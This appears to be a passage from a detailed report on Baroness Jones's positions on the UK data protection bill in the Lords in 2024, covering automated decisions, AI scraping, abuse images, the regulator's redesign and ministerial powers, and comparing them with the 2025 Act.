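Clement-Jones said he would prefer to delete Clause 14. Kidron and Harding spoke in favour of his proposal, and Harding thought society should debate the change fully before Parliament made it. Only Clement-Jones and Kamall signed the formal notice opposing the clause.

Labour did not sign the proposal to delete the clause, and neither Bassam nor Jones asked for deletion in these debates. Bassam said that the clause watered down people's protection, and Clement-Jones later quoted him in support of deleting it. But Bassam had also welcomed the idea of meaningful human involvement as one of the bill's positive changes, and Labour's amendments would have made little sense without the clause. If the committee had accepted all of them, an employer could still have let software reject an applicant on the basis of ordinary data, though the applicant would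 have been in a better position to challenge the rejection. Nobody put any of the amendments to a decision, and the committee agreed to the clause with only the government's technical changes.

Labour also wanted public bodies to be more open about their algorithms. Jones had signed Clement-Jones's Amendment 74, which would have made public bodies publish reports under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government scheme for explaining how and why they use such tools. Bassam spoke in support of the amendment. Camrose said the government was already making the standard a requirement for departments and that putting it into law too early could make it harder to adapt. Clement-Jones had asked him on 25 March who would make sure departments complied, and Camrose had admitted he did not know. Jones later tabled an amendment on the subject for Report stage.

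### Language models and scraped data

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text, much of which developers collect by "scraping" websites automatically. Jones signed Kidron's amendments on this practice. One would have made controllers assess in advance whether their use of the data was compatible with the purpose people had provided it for, and how those people could exercise their rights.

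Jones said that scraping should have been "a much more central focus of the Bill", according to Parallel Parliament's record. People often found out only much later that someone had reused their information, and language models could then misquote it or reproduce bias. She asked Camrose whether existing law was adequate for these models. He thought the amendment unnecessary because controllers already had to assess such risks. Under draft ICO guidance, developers could have a legitimate interest in scraping personal data, provided that they needed the data for that purpose and people's own interests did not outweigh theirs. Jones was also worried about enforcement, and said that people were a long way from being able to use their rights against these models in practice.

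On 9 May she raised the related problem of copyright. The singer Randy Travis had consented to the AI-generated vocals on a song he released after a stroke, but other artists were finding that AI tools copied their style without permission. She asked how the government was involving artists in deciding what to do. Camrose said the government was in close contact with them, but warned that AI developers might move their work abroad if one country imposed strict rules.

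Peers made similar complaints about Jones's own bill that autumn. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that several wanted the bill to protect the creative industries from scraping. One was Labour's Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, who said the law already required AI developers to obtain a licence. Copyright became the main dispute between the two Houses in 2025, and Jones now resisted Kidron's amendments. The 2025 Act requires ministers to report on AI and copyright but does not regulate scraping.

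### Abuse images and deepfakes

Kidron also led on Amendment 291, which would have created new offences related to using AI to make child abuse images. Peers debated it on 24 April, the last day of committee (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Jones had signed the amendment and quoted the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images. The charity had found abuse material on 275,000 web pages in the previous year, and a manual that encouraged offenders to use AI to remove the clothes from photographs of children and then blackmail the children.

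Jones said that it was not yet an offence to create child abuse images with AI. Camrose corrected her, saying it was already illegal to make, possess or share them, whether or not they showed a real child. The gap in the law concerned the AI models and files that people used to produce the images. Camrose argued that the amendment was too broad, because it could criminalise developers whose legitimate models others had misused, and people with harmless files that could produce abuse images only when combined. He offered to meet Kidron before Report stage.

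These objections were to the drafting, and it seems they could have been overcome. In July 2024 Kidron told the Lords that the Home Office had agreed to the offence in principle before the election interrupted the work (Parallel Parliament, *13 Baroness Kidron debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). The Labour government's Crime and Policing Bill, which was separate from the 2025 Act, later included an offence covering AI tools for making such images.

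In the debate on Amendment 291, Jones also said that leading AI companies should have to produce transparency and safety reports. This went well beyond data protection, and she proposed it as part of a general strategy for regulating AI, without an amendment to require it.

In the Lords on 8 May, she asked what ministers were doing before the general election about political deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of politicians). The Prime Minister, the Leader of the Opposition and the Mayor of London had been targets. She urged Camrose to use the bill to fill the "deepfake gap" that she said the Online Safety Act had left. He replied that it was already an offence to make false statements about a candidate's character or conduct, and that social media companies had to remove illegal deepfakes. He did not say whether he would consider using the bill. None of her early amendments for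 Report stage dealt with deepfakes.

### Automated decisions under the 2025 Act

As a minister, Jones introduced rules on automated decisions very similar to Clause 14. The 2025 Act replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. An employer can now let software reject a job applicant without needing an exception, unless the decision uses special categories of data. The employer must tell the applicant about the decision, allow them to contest it and provide a human review if they ask. The Act does not include Labour's earlier proposals for a competent reviewer, safeguards for partly automated decisions or personalised explanations.

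It largely settles the argument about "vary" as Jones had wanted. Ministers can add safeguards and specify how the existing ones should work, but they cannot amend Article 22C by regulations. They keep the power to decide what counts as meaningful human involvement, which her 2024 amendments would also have left in place.

Introducing the new bill in November 2024, Jones said that the changes since the old one "have been broadly welcomed", according to a note by the law firm HSF Kramer. But the note, *DUA (Lipa) Second Reading The AI void*, adds that one of peers' main complaints was the lack of protection against AI, including automated decisions. Clement-Jones attacked the remaining power, which he described as one to "redefine what ADM [automated decision-making] actually is". He said that it would increase the risk of biased and discriminatory decisions as the government and private companies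 used AI more.

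## Did she think ministers would gain too much power over the law and its regulator?

Jones thought several clauses gave ministers too much power, though she supported more of the regulator's redesign than Clement-Jones did. She objected to ministers setting priorities for the regulator. As the Delegated Powers Committee had recommended, she also tried to stop them from adding to the legal grounds for using personal data unless Parliament passed a new act. Once in office, Labour dropped the priorities but kept the power to add legal grounds.

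### A board in place of a single Commissioner

The regulator was legally one person, the Information Commissioner, and the ICO's staff worked under him. The bill would have transferred his powers to an Information Commission with a chair, other non-executive members and a chief executive. The sitting Commissioner would have become the first chair. Camrose said the reforms would bring the ICO's responsibilities into line with those of other regulators.

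According to Parallel Parliament, Jones called the new structure "the right way to go". She also welcomed stronger enforcement powers and the panels that would advise the regulator on its codes of practice, the official guidance on following the law in particular fields.

Under the new structure, the King would have appointed the chair of the regulator's board on a minister's recommendation, and ministers would have appointed the other non-executive members. Clement-Jones tabled more than 20 amendments to give Parliament these decisions. Jones signed none of them, which is a little surprising because the choice of members could influence a regulator for longer than any statement of priorities.

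Her own amendment on the board, Amendment 259 in UK Parliament's *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, dealt with industry. For two years after leaving, members could not have joined a business that had recently faced enforcement action or represented anyone in a case before the regulator. She wanted to find out what the government was doing about the "revolving door" between regulators and the companies they regulate. In *The ICO Isn’t Working and How Parliament Can Fix It* (2024), the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group had asked peers for protection against the same problem. It also wanted more distance between the regulator and the government.

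### Strategic priorities

Clause 32 would have let ministers issue a statement of their strategic priorities for data protection. The regulator would have had to publish a response and "have regard to" the priorities in its work. Jones said ministers would be required to publish a statement every three years, but in the Commons Whittingdale had described the clause as giving them a power to prepare one, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2023).

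Jones agreed with Clement-Jones and many outside groups that this "crosses the line into political involvement". She feared it would expose the regulator to political direction and manipulation. Camrose replied that the statement would give the regulator "helpful context". The regulator would have to take it into account but could act differently, so ministers could not use it to give orders.

The wording supports Camrose on that narrow point. A public body that must "have regard to" something has to consider it properly but can depart from it for good reason. The clause also exempted the regulator's work on any particular person, case or investigation, so ministers could not have used their priorities to stop an inquiry into a government department.

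Even so, "helpful context" was an understatement. The duty would have covered general choices, such as which industries to examine first and what guidance to write, and the regulator would have had to explain publicly how it would take account of the government's wishes. The regulator also supervises government departments, so ministers would have been setting priorities for a body meant to hold them to account. Jones was right that the clause would create political pressure, though "direction" overstated its wording.

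The Commissioner himself seemed less worried. In the ICO's *Information Commissioner's view on the DPDI Bill*, published shortly before Grand Committee, he still supported the bill overall and recalled that he had welcomed it as allowing the ICO to remain a "trusted, fair and independent regulator". He criticised the government at length over its failure to list high-risk activities and over the bank-data power, but he did not mention Clause 32. His silence counts against Jones's stronger claims but doesn't settle the matter, since much would have depended on how later ministers used the clause.

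Only Clement-Jones gave notice that he would oppose Clause 32. Jones said its wording lacked sufficient safeguards "in its current form", which suggests she might have accepted a tighter version. She tabled no amendment to tighten it, either for the start of the committee or in the first list for Report stage.

Ministers would also have been able to comment on the regulator's draft codes. Camrose again said that the Commissioner would have to consider their comments but need not act on them. Jones concentrated on delay. She signed Kidron's Amendment 142, which would have given the regulator 18 months to write any code it was told to prepare, and then required ministers to put the code before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. Camrose feared that a fixed deadline would lead to rushed drafting.

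### Complaints to the regulator

Jones and Clement-Jones disagreed about how much the regulator should have to do. His Amendment 138 would have replaced some of the bill's new objectives with duties to enforce the law fully and to investigate complaints to the extent appropriate. Jones said that the ICO did not have the resources to investigate every complaint and had to set priorities in the public interest. She thought the government's wording allowed for such priorities more clearly.

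She did like his proposal for "assured advice" in Amendment 140. It would have let a business ask the regulator how to follow the rules, and protected the business from enforcement if it followed the answer in full. Camrose objected that the regulator might have to give binding advice without knowing all the facts. The objection was reasonable, because a company that described its plans badly could have gained immunity for them.

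They disagreed again over Clause 44, which would have given people a right to complain directly to the controller and required it to respond without undue delay. Clause 45 would have let the Commissioner refuse a complaint if the controller was still dealing with it within the time allowed. Clement-Jones opposed Clause 44 to find out whether it would make it harder for people to complain to the regulator.

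Jones thought it sensible for people to use an organisation's own complaints procedure first, as they do before going to an ombudsman. She hoped that having to answer complaints would also discourage organisations from breaking the law. Camrose added that the regulator could spend less time on premature complaints and more on other work.

She was more doubtful about another part of Clause 45, which would have let the Commissioner refuse "vexatious or excessive" complaints. She had attacked the same words when they applied to subject access requests, and she now said that the ICO should not turn people away because they were distressed or angry. But the Commissioner would have had to give reasons for a refusal, and the person could have complained again. "On balance", she was content with the wording.

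### Biometrics and surveillance cameras

Clauses 147 and 148 would have abolished the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees how the police keep DNA and fingerprints and how public bodies use surveillance cameras. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of surveillance powers, would have taken over the casework.

Clement-Jones and Vaux gave notice to oppose both clauses. Jones did not sign, but she shared the concern about oversight and supported a compromise from the Conservative Lord Holmes of Richmond. He proposed a Biometrics Office within the new Information Commission, run by three specialist commissioners. It would have kept a public register of organisations that processed the public's biometric data, and could have fined those that failed to register. Camrose at first thought the office would be a separate organisation. When Jones corrected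 him, he apologised and promised to think about the proposal again.

Camrose defended abolishing the post by saying that responses to a 2021 consultation had supported simpler oversight and that other bodies, including the ICO, would leave no gap. The findings of a report commissioned by the previous holder of the post, Fraser Sampson, were different. Camrose said the report contradicted the consultation's outcome, but this did not show that the report was wrong.

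Jones's own amendments dealt instead with what counts as biometric data. The UK GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when an organisation uses it to identify a particular person. A shop camera that estimates customers' ages or moods from their faces without identifying them may therefore fall outside that protection. Amendment 238 would have extended the protection to this kind of classification. Amendment 286 would have made a similar change to the clause on oversight of police databases.

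Camrose thought Amendment 238 unnecessary because the general rules on personal data already applied. Under ICO guidance, organisations should also treat the data as specially protected if software drew conclusions about something like ethnic origin. That would cover a camera that guessed ethnicity, but not one that guessed only age or mood, which Jones's wording would have included. On Amendment 286, he said ministers could use a power in the bill to bring more databases, possibly including one of custody photographs, under the existing police oversight board.

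### Recognised legitimate interests

Jones's most direct challenge to ministers' powers concerned Clause 5. Controllers can already use personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests do not outweigh. Clause 5 would have added a ground without this balancing test, for "recognised legitimate interests" such as protecting national security, preventing crime, responding to emergencies and protecting children.

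Suppose a bank clerk suspects that a carer is stealing from an elderly customer and wants to tell the local council. Under the existing ground, the bank has to decide whether the customer's interest in privacy outweighs the reason for sharing the information. The new ground would only require the bank to show that sharing was necessary to protect a vulnerable person.

Jones asked why the government needed to remove the balancing test. Camrose said some organisations feared getting it wrong, and that carrying it out could delay urgent work. Clement-Jones answered that the existing test was flexible enough for emergencies. He also had legal advice that the word "necessary" might itself require organisations to consider people's rights, in which case the change would achieve little.

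The clause also let ministers change the list by regulations, a "Henry VIII power" to amend an act without passing another one. Jones's Amendment 12 would have removed this power, as the Delegated Powers Committee had advised. Hansard records her quoting the committee's view that the grounds for using data "go to the heart of the data protection legislation" and that only an act should change them. The committee had also thought the government's reasons for wanting the power were weak. The Lords Constitution Committee had raised similar concerns about Clauses 5 and 6. Jones's Amendment 22 would have removed the equivalent power in Clause 6 to change the conditions for reusing data for a new purpose.

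Camrose replied that ministers might need to add an urgent public-interest purpose quickly. They would first have to consider people's rights and children's need for protection, and consult the Information Commissioner. Both Houses would then have to approve the regulations. Clement-Jones had already said that this approval vote gave Parliament little control, because MPs had last rejected regulations of this kind in 1978. He had proposed a slower procedure with 60 days for comments on a draft, but said he much preferred Jones's amendment.

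When Camrose started to move on, Jones asked him again why ministers needed the power. The list was already so broad that she found it hard to imagine what they would want to add. He said that technology and the use of data could change unpredictably, and that because the list was exhaustive, the power to update it was a "safety measure".

His answer overstated the danger of leaving a purpose off the list. As he had said earlier in the debate, many organisations could still rely on the ordinary legitimate-interest ground if they carried out the balancing test. Removing ministers' power would have made it slower to exempt new purposes from that test, but not made all such uses of data unlawful. Camrose promised to keep considering the committee's recommendations. Jones did not move Amendment 12, and the clause went through committee unchanged.

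### The digital identity code

The bill also set up a system for approving digital verification services, companies that confirm people's identity online, for example when they apply for a job or rent a flat. Ministers would write the main code for these companies, called the trust framework, and decide what fees the companies paid, without needing to make regulations for either.

Jones again followed the Delegated Powers Committee. Her Amendment 177 would have required both Houses to approve the code and any revision of it. Her 18 amendments on fees would only have allowed either House to reject the regulations.

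Camrose defended flexibility by saying the sector was changing fast. Jones replied that Parliament did not need to approve rules for every type of service, but that the code should contain fundamental principles and some rights for users. She said that letting a minister write it alone was "simply not acceptable in terms of basic parliamentary democracy". If Camrose disliked her procedure, she told him, the government should find another way to involve Parliament. He promised to respond to the committee later but accepted neither proposal, not even the light control over fees.

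She also sympathised with Kamall and Vaux's proposal that organisations requiring an identity check should have to offer a non-digital alternative. She recalled that about 17% of people lacked proper digital access, and feared "a two-tier system" in which they could not use many services. She withdrew her amendment but expected to return to the issue.

### What Labour kept in the 2025 Act

The 2025 Act keeps the parts of the regulator's redesign that Jones had welcomed. As of 2026, the law replaces the single Commissioner with an Information Commission that has a board and chief executive, and ministers still have a large part in choosing the board. The Act omits the statement of strategic priorities and the provision for ministers to comment on draft codes. Introducing the new bill, Jones called the regulator "modernised, with clear strategic direction and stronger powers, and still independent",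 according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024). She quoted the Commissioner, who agreed that the changes would maintain his office's independence.

The Act also gives people the right to complain directly to controllers, as in Clause 44 of the Bill, but omits the Information Commissioner's power in Clause 45 to refuse complaints. It keeps the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and does not widen the definition of biometric data.

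Labour changed less where ministers' powers were at stake. Jones had wanted both Houses to approve the digital identity code, but ministers can still issue it without that approval. In opposition, she had been sympathetic to a proposal for a legal right to non-digital checks, but in November 2024 she only assured Vaux that people could go on using paper documents when they needed to.

The Act also keeps recognised legitimate interests and ministers' power to add to the list. In the same speech, Jones said that the government had "significantly tightened" this power. Ministers can now add only purposes that serve public-interest objectives listed in Article 23 of the UK GDPR. This should rule out purely commercial purposes, but Article 23 is broad and includes "important objectives of general public interest". The new limit does not resolve the Delegated Powers Committee's objection that only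 an Act of Parliament should change the grounds for using data, and the committee repeated its advice to remove the power.

Clement-Jones proposed removing it at the new bill's Report stage in January 2025. According to Parallel Parliament, he reminded peers that Jones had seen no compelling reason for recognised legitimate interests when she was in opposition. He said that as a minister she had argued that the list might need to change quickly, which had been Camrose's argument. He also described the earlier amendments as his own and said that she had supported them, but Amendment 12 was hers and he had supported it.

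Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, answered for the government in her place. He said that the new limits, consultation and votes in both Houses would ensure that ministers used the power "sparingly and responsibly", and that the government had to be able to act quickly if a new public-interest purpose arose. Camrose, now in opposition, agreed with the amendment in principle but did not support it. He asked how its "oversight mechanism" would work, although the amendment contained no such mechanism and only removed the power.

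Clement-Jones complained that both governments had been "steamrollering through" powers for ministers against the advice of Lords committees. He withdrew the amendment, and the power remained in the bill. Peers did accept a government amendment requiring ministers to consider that children "merit specific protection" before they add to the list.
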